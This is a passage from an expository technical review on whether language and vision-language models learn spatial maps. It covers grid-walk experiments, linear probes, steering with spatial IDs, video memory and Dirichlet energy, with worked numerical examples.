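Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, studied the question in the architecture that language models use. They trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on walks through four-by-four grids written as text, much like the example above. Every grid had new random names for its junctions, so the model couldn't memorise them.

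The first model, called the Foraging model, learned to continue random walks of 120 steps. The second learned to write the shortest path between two junctions after reading a walk that visited all 16 junctions exactly once. The third started as a copy of the second and was trained further on the same task, but it read random walks of 10 to 50 steps instead.

| Model | On its own task | On a larger, five-by-five grid | Layers that need the earlier direction words |
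|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | Over 96% of steps correct after 30 steps of context | 98.3% of steps correct | For loops of four or more steps, only those before layer 8 |
| Shortest path | 100% of paths correct | 3.6% of edge-to-edge paths correct | All, to a decreasing degree |
| Shortest path, then random walks | Over 97% of paths correct | 42.2% of paths correct | All, to a decreasing degree |

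The Foraging model's accuracy was 100% after two or three steps, fell to 71% at around 11 and recovered to over 96% beyond 30. At first the model strongly favoured reversing its last move, which is a safe choice because early in a walk the previous junction is often the only neighbour whose name has appeared. Several attention heads in layer 1 attended to that junction. The preference faded as the walk grew longer, so the network used a local rule when it had little information and something else later.

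Two kinds of evidence suggest that the model used a map. In the Foraging model, a linear probe on the hidden states explained about 93% of the variance in a junction's grid coordinates by layer 8 ($R^2$ of about 0.93). The researchers also set the hidden states of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to a chosen layer, then had the model complete a loop. For loops of four to twelve steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers and 100% from layer 8 onward, so by that layer other tokens held everything the model needed. For two-step loops, which the reversal rule can solve, accuracy recovered fully by layer 2.

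The intervention's result could also arise if the model had already computed the answer to that particular loop by layer 8. It would then no longer depend on the direction words, whether or not it had built a map. A stricter test would change the coordinates in the hidden states and check whether the answer changes to match.

In the shortest-path models, accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these models keep recomputing position from the sequence of moves. The second model also represented junctions that mirror each other across the middle of the grid almost identically, a shortcut that suited its training walks. It still scored 100% on its own task, so perfect accuracy was not evidence that it had learned a map.

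The paper attributes the difference to exploratory versus goal-directed data, but the scoring also differed. The Foraging model had to predict every step of its walks, whereas the other two were scored only on the path they wrote at the end. The third model had random walks in its input and still didn't switch to the map-like algorithm, so having to predict the exploration may matter more than seeing it.

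### What text alone teaches

The blind agents, the Minecraft predictor and the GPT-2 models were all small networks trained for one purpose, in worlds where knowing the layout was useful. They are good evidence that ordinary networks can learn map-like representations without being given a map, though the GPT-2 study also shows the risk of inferring a network's algorithm from its score. The evidence is weak for large models, because most web text and video can be predicted quite well without knowing the spatial layout, and a large model has many other regularities to learn. Finding out whether a large model has learned a layout therefore requires examining its hidden states directly.

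The language part of a multimodal model usually learns from text before it receives any images. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that represent spatial relations in the activations of a small, text-only Llama 3.2 model. They gave it sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes recovered the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because each sentence states it.

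If the model encodes directions spatially, its vector for "behind" should point the opposite way from its vector for "in front". At layer 24, the two were about 84 degrees away from being opposites, which is close to unrelated. The gap fell to about 6 degrees only after the researchers reduced the vectors to their three main dimensions. Left and right were nearly opposite even without the reduction. The model's hidden states therefore contain a clear three-dimensional pattern, but it is a small part of how they represent these words.

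Tehenan and colleagues then added these direction vectors to the hidden states and asked the model where the object was. The model named the intended direction in 74.3% of 600 trials, including 100% of those for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5% of those for "behind". A trial counted as a success if the model produced the right word, so the vectors may have made that word more likely without moving any object in an internal space.

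Results are weaker when the text doesn't state the answer. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave text-only models problems that required combining several relations, rotating a viewpoint or following a series of moves. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tested in English, linear probes for relative position peaked at an $R^2$ of 0.37 at layer 19, and the signal declined sharply toward the last layers. For orientation after a rotation, $R^2$ was about zero. The model answered 49% of the relation problems correctly, 62% of the movement problems and 28% of the rotation problems.

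The probes did about as well on a Llama 3 model as on Qwen, but the Llama model answered at most 4% of the questions correctly. Its score is so low that it probably failed to follow the answer format, and the gap shows how much probe results and answers can differ. All these models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters, so the low values don't indicate what the largest current models have learned from text.

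### What vision and video encoders already carry

A multimodal model may also inherit spatial information from its vision encoder. In *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared ten pretrained networks on videos of static indoor scenes. They left each network unchanged and trained small decoders on its features. One test is especially close to memory because the decoder must give the direction from the camera to an object that appeared earlier in the video but is now out of view.

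| Network | Main training | Depth error (lower is better) | Camera-pose score (higher is better) | Error in the hidden object's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.139 | 0.387 | 32.8° |
| VideoMAE | Filling in hidden parts of videos | 0.297 | 0.203 | 36.5° |
| V-JEPA2 | Predicting features of hidden parts of videos | 0.271 | 0.185 | 45.3° |
| DINOv2 | Still images, without labels | 0.142 | 0.041 | 65.4° |
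| Qwen2.5-VL | Images, video and text | 0.224 | 0.027 | 68.6° |

DINOv2 is nearly as good as Fast3R at estimating depth but much worse at locating objects that have left the view. Across the ten networks, those that were better at estimating the camera's pose also tended to be better at locating these objects (a rank correlation of 0.76). The correlation with depth estimation was much weaker. This makes geometric sense because placing an unseen object requires knowing how the camera has moved since the object was visible.

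The two video encoders that learned by filling in missing content beat the image encoder on this test, as the argument from prediction suggests. But the networks also differ in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Fast3R had an unfair advantage, since its training data included some of the test scenes. Qwen2.5-VL, the only multimodal language model in the group, may have had a disadvantage because the comparison used its last layer, and An and colleagues found that spatial information in text models fades before the last layer.

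Two further tests show that the models use local rules. In the first, Yin and colleagues compared the decoders' accuracy when given the whole video and when given only the current frame. The earlier frames reduced V-JEPA2's error by about 10 degrees but VideoMAE's by only 2 degrees, which is within the margin of error. VideoMAE's good score may therefore come mostly from cues in the current view. In the second test, a predictor trained on V-JEPA2's features had to pick out the next frame's features from a pool of candidates. It succeeded 13.0% of the time, while copying the last frame's features succeeded 19.9% of the time.

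### What training on spatial questions adds

Developers can also train a model for spatial knowledge directly, using millions of questions about distances, directions and viewpoints. Software computes many of the answers from annotated 3D scans, so the model learns from facts derived from a map without being given the map itself.

The largest such effort here is SenseNova-SI, a model family presented in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*. Its developers at SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University collected about 8.5 million question-answer pairs. They generated 4.5 million of these themselves, emphasizing changes of viewpoint, which earlier collections had neglected. They then trained existing models on the data without changing their architecture. One of these models, InternVL3-8B, improved from 42.1 to 68.8 on VSI-Bench and from 41.5 to 85.7 on MindCube,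 which asks about scenes seen from a few viewpoints. Its score fell from 76.3 to 72.0 on EmbSpatial, which tests spatial relations in first-person views.

There are signs that the model learned more than question patterns. Its MindCube score dropped from 85.6 to 52.5 without images, whereas an earlier model trained on that benchmark's own questions scored about 51 with or without images. Still, 52.5 is well above the 33 expected from guessing. In a separate experiment, training only on matching first-person and outside views of the same activity improved performance at finding paths through mazes.

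The developers also trained the model on at most 16 frames per video, and it still worked well with 32 and 64. They take this as evidence that it builds a coherent spatial structure, but a model that picks out the most useful frame would also cope with more frames. All of this evidence comes from the model's answers, so it can't show whether training created a layout or better ways of comparing views. The gains shrank as the data grew, and the developers doubt that more data alone will bring models to human level.

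*Cambrian-S* describes a smaller training set of about 590,000 questions, none of them about route planning. In a comparison of training sets, the full set still raised the route-planning score from 24.6 to 36.6, which suggests some transfer. Scores improved much more on skills the questions did cover, rising from 31.3 to 61.5 for relative direction and from 33.0 to 76.6 for order of appearance.

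### Learning from prediction error

Cambrian-S reaches a similar conclusion about data. Its model did well on short videos, but accuracy on the recall test described in the previous section fell from 38.3% on ten-minute videos to 6.0% on one-hour videos, and to zero on longer ones. The paper proposes adding prediction to the training.

The model has a small extra network that predicts the visual features of the next frame, one second ahead. This network trains on the difference between the predicted and actual features, alongside the model's ordinary question-answering training. When the model later processes a video, the size of that difference measures surprise. The system compresses unsurprising frames before storing them, and when memory is full it merges or drops the least surprising ones. To answer a question, it retrieves the stored frames that best match the question. When it counts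 segment by segment, it treats a surprising frame as the boundary between two rooms.

With this memory, recall stayed at 40.0% on one-hour videos. In a counting test with questions throughout the video, the system scored 38% on ten-minute videos and about 28% on two-hour videos, while commercial live assistants from OpenAI and Google scored under 15% even on the ten-minute videos. Prediction error also worked better than measuring how much each frame differs from the last, so the extra network had learned something about what normally comes next.

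That something need not be a layout. The frame-matching program of Udandarao and colleagues scored higher than the system on recall without using a layout. When they replayed the same rooms in the counting test, the system's counts grew almost in proportion to the number of replays. They also note that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model without a purpose-built memory, scored 41.5% on the one-hour recall videos, about the same as Cambrian-S with its memory.

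In a reply that Udandarao and colleagues printed with their paper, the Cambrian-S team accepted the experiments as sound but disputed the conclusion about recall. The frame-matching program is told which object to look for while it processes the video, whereas they meant the model to receive the question only afterwards. The objection is fair, because deciding what to keep is much harder without the question. They conceded the point about counting, and said they had left repeated rooms out of the benchmark because including them makes a general solution much harder to find. A map would also be most useful for repeated rooms, because surprise alone can't show whether the camera has been in a room before.

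## Reading object positions from hidden states

Researchers use two main methods to look for an object's position in hidden states. They try to predict the position from the hidden state with a linear probe, and they use steering to change the part of the hidden state that seems to encode the position and see whether the model's answer changes.

### The linear probe

A linear probe takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

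$$\hat y = Wh+b$$

If $\hat y$ is a pair of coordinates, the matrix $W$ has two rows and $b$ is a pair of constants. If the probe instead classifies positions into categories such as left, middle and right, it computes a score for each category and picks the highest. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the model unchanged. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method, using image-recognition networks.

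To train a probe, researchers show the model images with known object positions, save the hidden states of certain tokens at one layer, and pair each state with the correct position. A hidden state often has several thousand numbers. With fewer training examples than that, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so only its accuracy on new examples is informative.

It also matters how much the test examples differ from the training examples. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 90 images of three coloured squares in a row. The probes identified the left, middle and right squares almost perfectly in 30 other images, but those images had the same six colours in the same three places, only in new combinations.

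In a harder test, the researchers shifted the whole row sideways, so that the leftmost square in one version was where the rightmost square was in the other. Probes on the vision encoder of Gemma 3, a small Google model, scored 100% on the version they were trained on but at most 10% on the shifted one, below the 33% expected from guessing. These probes had learned each square's location in the image rather than its order in the row. But a probe trained on both versions reached 99% by the encoder's tenth layer. The hidden states therefore contained both location and order, and the training data determined which one a probe decoded.

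An object's kind can also predict its position. If the sofas in the training images are always near the bottom, a probe can succeed by detecting sofas. Testing the probe on kinds of objects absent from training removes this shortcut.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces another safeguard, the control task, for probes that identify parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it, which the probe can do only by memorising the label for each word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task was much weaker evidence about the hidden states. They call the difference in scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. A spatial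 version would randomly assign a position label to each kind of object, for example "left" to every cup and "right" to every lamp, wherever they stood.

A selective probe may still be reading something that only correlates with the property of interest. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* gives the example of probes for the truth of a statement, which failed on negated statements. A depth probe could similarly be reading an object's height in the image, because objects further away on a floor appear higher in a photograph. Failure is also hard to interpret because, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that a linear function can't read the property at the chosen point in the model.

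Probes can also recover the positions of visual tokens without showing that the model has located any object. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) used 50,000 photographs to train probes that predict each visual token's row and column. In two families of open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, accuracy was high early in the vision encoder and low by its last layers, then rose again in the language model, peaking between layers 7 and 13. But the language model receives its visual tokens in a fixed order, so it could in principle work out their rows and columns by counting, whatever the picture shows. To answer a question about where a lamp is, it must also link the lamp to a position.

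### Swapping an image with its mirror image

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, looked for that connection in the words of the question. They asked a model, for example, whether a dog was to the left or right of a cat, once with a photograph and once with its mirror image. At one chosen layer, they replaced some of the hidden states from the first run with those from the second, then let the model finish. They measured the effect as

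$$\text{belief shift}=\frac{p_{\text{photo}}-p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{photo}}-p_{\text{mirror}}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's score for the answer that is correct for the original photograph. If $p$ is 0.9 for the photograph, 0.1 for the mirror image and 0.3 after the swap, the belief shift is 0.75, meaning that swapping the hidden states accounted for three quarters of the difference in score between the two images.

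Swapping the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers and little in late ones, while swapping all the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. Swapping only the words for the two objects changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. Those words don't yet carry the location before that band, and changing them no longer matters after it, presumably because the model has already used the information at other tokens.

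As a control, Kang and colleagues changed the colours in the picture instead of mirroring it, and the belief shifts became erratic, ranging from about −20 to 20. This control is weak because new colours barely affect a left-or-right answer, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Swapping the same number of other words, chosen at random, was a better check and had only a small effect.

The hidden states of other words that identify something in the picture can also carry its location. In another test on 100 images, two objects stayed in place but exchanged colours. Swapping the hidden states of the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer much more than swapping those of other words.

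### Extracting a spatial ID

Kang and colleagues suspected that the hidden state of an object word is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for its location. They call the location part a spatial ID. To isolate it, they pasted images of 3D objects onto random natural backgrounds, placing each object in every cell of a 4 by 4 grid.

Let $\phi(o;i,j)$ be the hidden state of the word for object $o$, at one layer, when the object is in cell $(i,j)$. The first step is to average over the 16 cells, which gives the object's mean $\bar\phi(o)$. Subtracting this mean removes what the word's hidden states have in common wherever the object is, including most of what they encode about the object itself. The last step is to average the remainders over all $N$ objects:

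$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi(o_n;i,j)-\bar\phi(o_n)\right]$$

A small invented case has two objects, two cells and hidden states of only two numbers:

| | In the left cell | In the right cell | Mean | Left minus mean | Right minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (6, 1) | (6, 5) | (6, 3) | (0, −2) | (0, 2) |
| Dog | (2, 3) | (4, 7) | (3, 5) | (−1, −2) | (1, 2) |
| Average | | | | (−0.5, −2) | (0.5, 2) |

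The bottom row gives the two spatial IDs, and their difference, (1, 4), is the direction from left to right. Suppose a lamp, which was not used in the extraction, has a mean hidden state of (9, 4) and a hidden state of (9.25, 5) in a new picture. Subtracting the mean leaves (0.25, 1), which is half of the right-hand ID, so the lamp should be halfway between the centre and the right-hand position.

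To steer the model in the same example, we add (1, 4) to the hidden state for a cup on the left. This gives (7, 5), which is close to (6, 5), the actual hidden state for a cup on the right. If the model relies on this part of the hidden state, it should now answer as if the cup were on the right.

In the real models, Kang and colleagues averaged the differences between cells to get a horizontal and a vertical direction. Plotted along these directions, the 16 spatial IDs from middle layers formed an approximate 4 by 4 grid. The hidden state for the word "left" was nearest to the leftmost IDs. But in some models the two directions were strongly correlated, so these models may partly confuse horizontal with vertical position.

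The IDs were similar for objects of different sizes. They were also similar when the prompt only asked whether the objects were in the image, so models seem to attach a location to an object's name even when they aren't asked for one.

### Reversing answers by steering

Kang and colleagues then tried steering on COCO-spatial, a set of everyday photographs with labelled spatial relations. In 11 open models, they changed the hidden state of an object word by adding the spatial ID most likely to reverse the answer and subtracting the ID for the mirror-image cell. They counted a reversal when the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite flipped. In the median model, steering caused a reversal on about 64% of questions, compared with 29.5% for random noise of the same size.

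The noise figure is high because the researchers scaled each ID to five times the length of the hidden state it was changing, and a disturbance that large can disrupt an answer whatever its direction. They also reported the layers where the IDs worked best and compared noise there, which somewhat favours the IDs. The better evidence is that the answers changed in line with the positions the IDs encode. The further right an ID came from, the more it favoured "right" over "left", whichever answer was correct. Moving an object's ID toward a second object also made "near" more likely than "far". In LLaVA, horizontal steering had no effect on answers about above and below.

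In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering the object words reversed 72% of answers, while applying the same IDs to the words "left" and "right" still reversed 48%. Either some location information spreads to neighbouring words, or the model is easy to disturb there as well.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, applied the idea to a harder question, asking which quarter of the picture an object was in. At the best layer, steering moved the answer to the intended quarter more often than noise did, by 16 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 9 in its 32-billion-parameter version and 33 in Janus-Pro-7B, the highest of ten models. Directions for the wrong axis and changes to other words had almost no effect. The mechanism is therefore specific to location, but the 64% figure overstates its strength because it comes from questions with two answers and very strong steering.

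The models' errors are further evidence that they use these locations. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, wrong answers tended to occur when the spatial IDs in the object words put the objects in the wrong order. When Kang and colleagues inserted the correct IDs at LLaVA's first layer, its accuracy on artificial images rose by 13.4%. Inserting correct IDs improved Llama by only about 1%, and only in middle layers. They also trained a small Qwen model with an extra penalty for incorrect spatial IDs. After 3,200 training steps, it scored 91% on COCO-spatial, compared with 85% for a copy trained without the penalty.

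### Where the IDs might come from

Kang and colleagues also offer a simplified derivation of why such IDs would appear. Suppose that the visual token for patch $p$ is a sum:

$$x_p=s_p+P\,\psi(p)+\varepsilon_p$$

Here $s_p$ describes what the patch shows, and $\varepsilon_p$ is a small remainder. The positional encoding $\psi(p)$ is a list of numbers that marks the patch's place in the picture, which the matrix $P$ converts to the model's format. When the model processes the word "dog", attention focuses on the patch $p^*$ that shows the dog and adds $W_{\text{out}}W_V\,x_{p^*}$ to the word's hidden state, where $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_V$ are fixed weights. If the dog moves to another patch, $\psi$ changes but $s$ doesn't. Subtracting the average over all places therefore removes the content and leaves

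$$\Delta(p^*)\approx W_{\text{out}}W_VP\left(\psi(p^*)-\bar\psi\right)$$

Nothing in this expression depends on the dog, so every object in the same place should get the same ID.

To test this, Kang and colleagues fitted a linear map from positional encodings to spatial IDs in three models. A flat grid should need only two independent directions, but a map with two explained just 46% to 61% of the variance, while a map with three explained 85% to 90%. The researchers suggest that the third direction represents distance from the centre. The result is consistent with the derivation but is not a strong test of it, because they fitted and scored the map on the same positions.

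LLaVA-1.5-7B had trouble with depth, as one would expect if spatial IDs derive from positions in a flat picture. Changing the height in an object's spatial ID altered the model's answers about front and behind as well as above and below, so the model had no separate direction for depth. The paper is inconsistent about how these relations pair up. Its steering results link "above" with "front", but one passage on word positions links "above" with "behind", as one would expect from photographs of objects on a floor.

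### Temporal IDs in video models

Kang and colleagues used the same procedure to look for representations of time. They made eight-frame videos in which objects appeared at different moments, and extracted an ID for each frame from the object words. In LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5-VL, these temporal IDs ran roughly from early to late, although the last frame was often far from the rest. On real videos, adding a later ID made LLaVA-Video favour "after" over "before". Reversing the frame order, the equivalent of mirroring a picture, also pointed to the middle layers, but the results were noisier.

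Two of these models get the timing of each frame only from a text description of the video's length and number of frames, so the derivation from positional encodings can't be the whole explanation. In a small test on LLaVA-Video, with eight moments and three positions, the directions for time and place were clearly separate.

### A second account of binding

Cui and colleagues agree that models represent location separately from an object's identity, but they place the main source of location information earlier, in the vision encoder. They asked models questions such as what colour the square to the left of the green one was, and applied probes to the visual tokens just before these enter the language model. The probes were trained only on squares but also gave consistent predictions for the empty background. When the squares were in a horizontal row, the vertical strip of background above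 and below each square carried the same position as the square.

The researchers tested whether the strips matter by swapping the position information on the left and right while keeping the colours in place. Swapping whole strips in Qwen2-VL-7B switched the answer to the square on the other side. The swap had this effect at the output of the vision encoder and in the language model up to layer 24. Swapping only the tokens that showed the squares did not reliably change the answer.

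They then removed all position information from the visual tokens. Qwen's accuracy on the coloured squares fell from 100% to 60%, still well above the 33% expected from guessing. Exchanging the square tokens alone in layers 11 to 20 now changed the answer, so the language model had built a weaker position signal of its own. This signal mostly encoded order within the row, whereas the vision encoder's signal also included absolute position in the picture. Pixtral-12B was an exception among the five models. Its language model seemed to construct the order using little position information from the vision encoder, and Pixtral answered only 55% of the questions about squares correctly.

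For real photographs, Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to every visual token. This corrected 40% of Gemma 3 4B's errors on COCO-spatial and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. These figures use the best strength for each question, chosen with knowledge of the answer. When one fixed strength was used for all questions, including those originally answered correctly, Qwen's accuracy rose from 60% to 71%, but Gemma's rose only from 53% to 54% because the change also made some correct answers wrong. Since every token receives the same addition, the method can't give the model the position of any particular object. It is unclear how the method strengthens the signal, and the comparison with random directions shows only that arbitrary changes work less well.

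| | Kang and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Is the dog left or right of the cat? | What colour is the square left of the green one? |
| Tokens they changed | Mainly object words in the question | Visual tokens, with and without background |
| Main place of the signal | Object words in middle layers | Vision encoder output, spread over the picture |
| Role of the language model | Attaches locations to words and reasons with them | Uses the encoder's signal and can partly replace it |

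Part of the disagreement comes from using two kinds of question. In the first, both objects have a word that can carry a location. The second never names the colour it asks for, so the model has to go back to the visual tokens to find it. But the derivation by Kang and colleagues conflicts with the results from the strips. It assumes that a word gets its location from the patch that shows the object, which is too simple if the surrounding background carries much of the position signal.

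In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) connected the two accounts by intervening on both the visual tokens and the object words in the same models. They took the visual tokens' hidden states from an image with two objects swapped and inserted them into a run with the original image. The location signal in the object words moved in the corresponding direction, and the answer reversed in 51% to 69% of cases, averaged over layers. Steering the object words directly reversed 75% to 94% of answers at the best layer, far more than steering by the same amount in random directions. The visual tokens and the object words therefore look like successive stages of one process, at least for simple left-or-right and above-or-below questions about artificial scenes with two or three objects.

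Song and colleagues also found location IDs when they replaced the picture with a written description, even in the text-only language models that the multimodal ones were built on. The positional encodings of image patches can't explain these IDs. The language model may have a general way of marking where things are, which it applies to both text and pictures.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with these findings, because they found with probes that position information had largely vanished by the end of the vision encoder. However, they tested different models on a much finer task, which was to predict the exact row and column of each token in varied photographs. An encoder might preserve left, middle and right while losing the exact column. No study here applied both kinds of probe to the same model, so it is still unclear how much position information the language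 model has to reconstruct.

### A place in the picture is not a place in the room

A spatial ID represents where an object appears in an image. If a lamp is in the centre of the frame and the camera turns left, the lamp moves to the right side of the image and should get a different ID, although it has not moved in the room. Two lamps in the same direction from the camera, one 2 m away and the other 5 m away, would get nearly the same ID if filmed one at a time. The images used to extract the IDs showed objects pasted onto backgrounds, so they had no real distances.

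A spatial ID and a temporal ID together give only a frame, a row and a column, like the position markers on visual tokens. An object's position in the room also depends on depth and the camera's pose. Hidden states would be evidence of a room layout only if the lamp's position in the room, as decoded from them, stayed the same when the camera turned.

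## Whether the hidden layout matches physical space

In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) looked for hidden states that are similar for objects near each other in the scene, which would be closer to a room's layout than spatial IDs are. They concluded that ordinary multimodal models contain a topological map, a record of which objects are next to each other, obscured by much stronger information about colour and shape. They also argued mathematically that this map converges to the x, y and z coordinates of physical space. Their experiments give some support to the first conclusion, but the second depends on conditions that neither their scenes nor real rooms meet.

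### A thousand artificial scenes

Wang and Gao generated 1,000 scenes of simple shapes, such as cubes and spheres, in eight colours on a flat floor of 8 by 8 units. The main text gives 6 to 12 objects per scene, but an appendix gives 3 to 8. Colour and shape were unrelated to position, so a probe couldn't predict an object's position from its appearance. For each scene they rendered 16 frames from a moving camera and gave them to two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B.

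One object covers many visual tokens in many frames. To get a single vector per object, Wang and Gao averaged the hidden states $h_{p,t}$ of the patches $p$ that show it in frame $t$, then averaged over the $T$ frames:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\sum_p c_{p,t}\,h_{p,t}}{\sum_p c_{p,t}}$$

The weight $c_{p,t}$ is the share of the patch that the object covers. It is calculated from exact object outlines supplied by the rendering software. The model never receives these outlines.

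Position was hard to decode from these vectors. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes identified an object's shape every time and its colour 51% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A linear probe for the x-coordinate did slightly worse than always predicting the average ($R^2$ of −0.09). The directions that encode colour accounted for about 140 times as much of the vectors' squared length as those that encode position.

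The probe for the z-coordinate did better, with an $R^2$ of 0.28. Wang and Gao attribute this to depth cues. But z is height in their scene generator, and every object rests on the floor, so the height of an object's centre depends only on its size. If the probe used the same coordinate, it may have detected the objects' size rather than their depth.

### Removing what an object looks like

A red cube stands in different places in different scenes. Averaging its vectors over many scenes should therefore cancel the positions and leave only what all red cubes have in common. Wang and Gao computed such an average for each of the 24 combinations of colour and shape. They then found the 23 main directions of these averages, wrote them as the columns of a matrix $B$, and removed everything that lies along them:

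$$\tilde h(o)=h(o)-BB^{\top}h(o)$$

If a vector had two numbers, the first encoding colour and the second position, this step would set the first to zero. It removes more than the method of Kang and colleagues, who subtracted only each object's average.

To measure the effect, Wang and Gao ranked the pairs of objects in each scene by how similar their vectors were and by how close they were in space, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.01 for the original vectors. It rose to 0.31 after they removed four directions and to 0.61 after they removed all 23, while the colour probe's accuracy fell to 13%, about chance. The vectors matched the scene best in the middle layers, where the other methods also found location information.

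### A map that averaging could create

A correlation of 0.61 is substantial, but the averaging over frames might produce much of it. In the simplest version of the videos, the camera follows a 180-degree arc around the objects, and the default version adds random changes of distance, height, aim and tilt. Take a distant camera at angle $\theta$ on the arc and an object at $(X,Y)$ on the floor, measured from the centre. If we ignore perspective, the object's horizontal and vertical positions in the frame are

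$$u(\theta)=-X\sin\theta+Y\cos\theta,\qquad v(\theta)=-k\,(X\cos\theta+Y\sin\theta)$$

where $k$ depends on how steeply the camera looks down. Over the half circle, $\cos\theta$ averages zero and $\sin\theta$ averages about 0.64. The object's average position in the frames is therefore about $(-0.64X,\,-0.64kY)$, which is a floor plan, turned around and stretched.

Visual tokens carry information about their place in the picture, so averaging their hidden states over such a camera path could yield a floor plan even if the model never combined two views. A decoder that receives only each object's average picture position would test this explanation, but Wang and Gao don't report one. They also made videos in which the camera moves among the objects at eye height, often showing only one object or none. This shortcut would work less well on those videos, but the paper gives no separate results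 for them.

Because the averaging leaves a single vector per object, it also rules out a useful test of whether an object's decoded position stays the same when the camera turns.

### The colour test

Wang and Gao also tested whether colour interferes with the model's answers. They re-rendered 50 scenes, once with the objects' colours swapped and once with their positions swapped. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered the same questions about all three versions, for example whether the purple sphere or the cyan cube was closer to the magenta cube. Swapping colours changed 41.0% of its answers about distance, and swapping positions changed 48.6%. Wang and Gao expected the colour swap not to affect a model that relies on positions, since no object had moved. They concluded that colour dominates Qwen2.5-VL-7B's spatial reasoning.

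That expectation is wrong because the questions identify objects by colour, so a model with a perfect map should sometimes change its answer when the colours are swapped. Suppose a magenta, a purple and a cyan cube stand in a row at 0, 1 and 3 m. The purple cube is closer to the magenta cube than the cyan one is. If the colours are rearranged to purple, cyan and magenta, the cyan cube is closer. In scenes with mixed shapes, the object in the question may not exist after the swap.

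A model that picks at random between two objects would also change about half its answers. The paper doesn't report how many answers were correct, so figures of 41.0% and 48.6% could come from a model that follows the layout, one that follows colours or one that picks at random.

The yes-or-no questions about left, right, front and behind are more informative. Scrambling the positions should change many of the correct answers, but the model changed only 7.3% of its answers. This supports Wang and Gao's broader suspicion that the model's answers depend little on positions.

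### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the vectors fit a scene, Wang and Gao used Dirichlet energy, which is low when nearby objects have similar vectors. Each pair of objects gets a weight that shrinks with the distance between their true positions $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\tau^2}\right),\qquad E=\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

The kernel width $\tau$ sets how far apart two objects can be and still count as neighbours. Each term in the sum is a weight times the squared difference between the two objects' vectors, so a large difference adds much to the sum only when the objects are neighbours.

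Take three objects on a line at 0, 1 and 3, with $\tau=1$. The pair at distance 1 has a weight of 0.607, the pair at distance 2 has 0.135 and the pair at distance 3 has 0.011. If the model represents each object by a single number and those numbers are also 0, 1 and 3, the energy is

$$0.607\times1+0.135\times4+0.011\times9\approx1.25$$

An energy of 1.25 is hard to interpret alone, because multiplying all the features by ten would raise it a hundredfold. Wang and Gao therefore divided the energy by its average across random reassignments of the vectors to the objects. In this example, the squared difference for any pair averages (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.67, over all reassignments. Multiplying by the total weight of 0.753 gives 3.51, so the ratio is 0.36. A ratio below 1 means the features match the scene better than an average random assignment would.

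Other features for the same three objects reveal what the ratio misses:

| Features of the objects at 0, 1 and 3 | Energy | Average over shufflings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 (the true positions) | 1.25 | 3.51 | 0.36 |
| 0, 2, 6 (everything doubled) | 4.99 | 14.06 | 0.36 |
| 3, 0, 1 (wrong order) | 5.64 | 3.51 | 1.60 |
| 0, 0, 3 (first two objects in one place) | 1.32 | 4.52 | 0.29 |
| 0, 0.33, 3 (the lowest possible ratio) | 1.13 | 4.08 | 0.28 |

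The ratio rises when the objects are in the wrong order but doesn't change with scale. It is lower when the first two objects share one position than when all three are in their true positions. A falling ratio therefore means that neighbours are becoming more alike, not necessarily that the layout is becoming more accurate.

### From a graph to x, y and z

Wang and Gao's first theorem describes the features with the lowest energy. It treats the objects as points in a network, with objects $i$ and $j$ joined by a link of strength $w_{ij}$. The graph Laplacian is a matrix with each object's total link strength on the diagonal and the negative link strengths everywhere else. Each of its eigenvectors assigns one number to every object, and in those with small eigenvalues, strongly linked objects get similar numbers. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives every object the same number,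 so it carries no information about position. The next ones separate the objects while keeping strongly linked ones as close together as possible.

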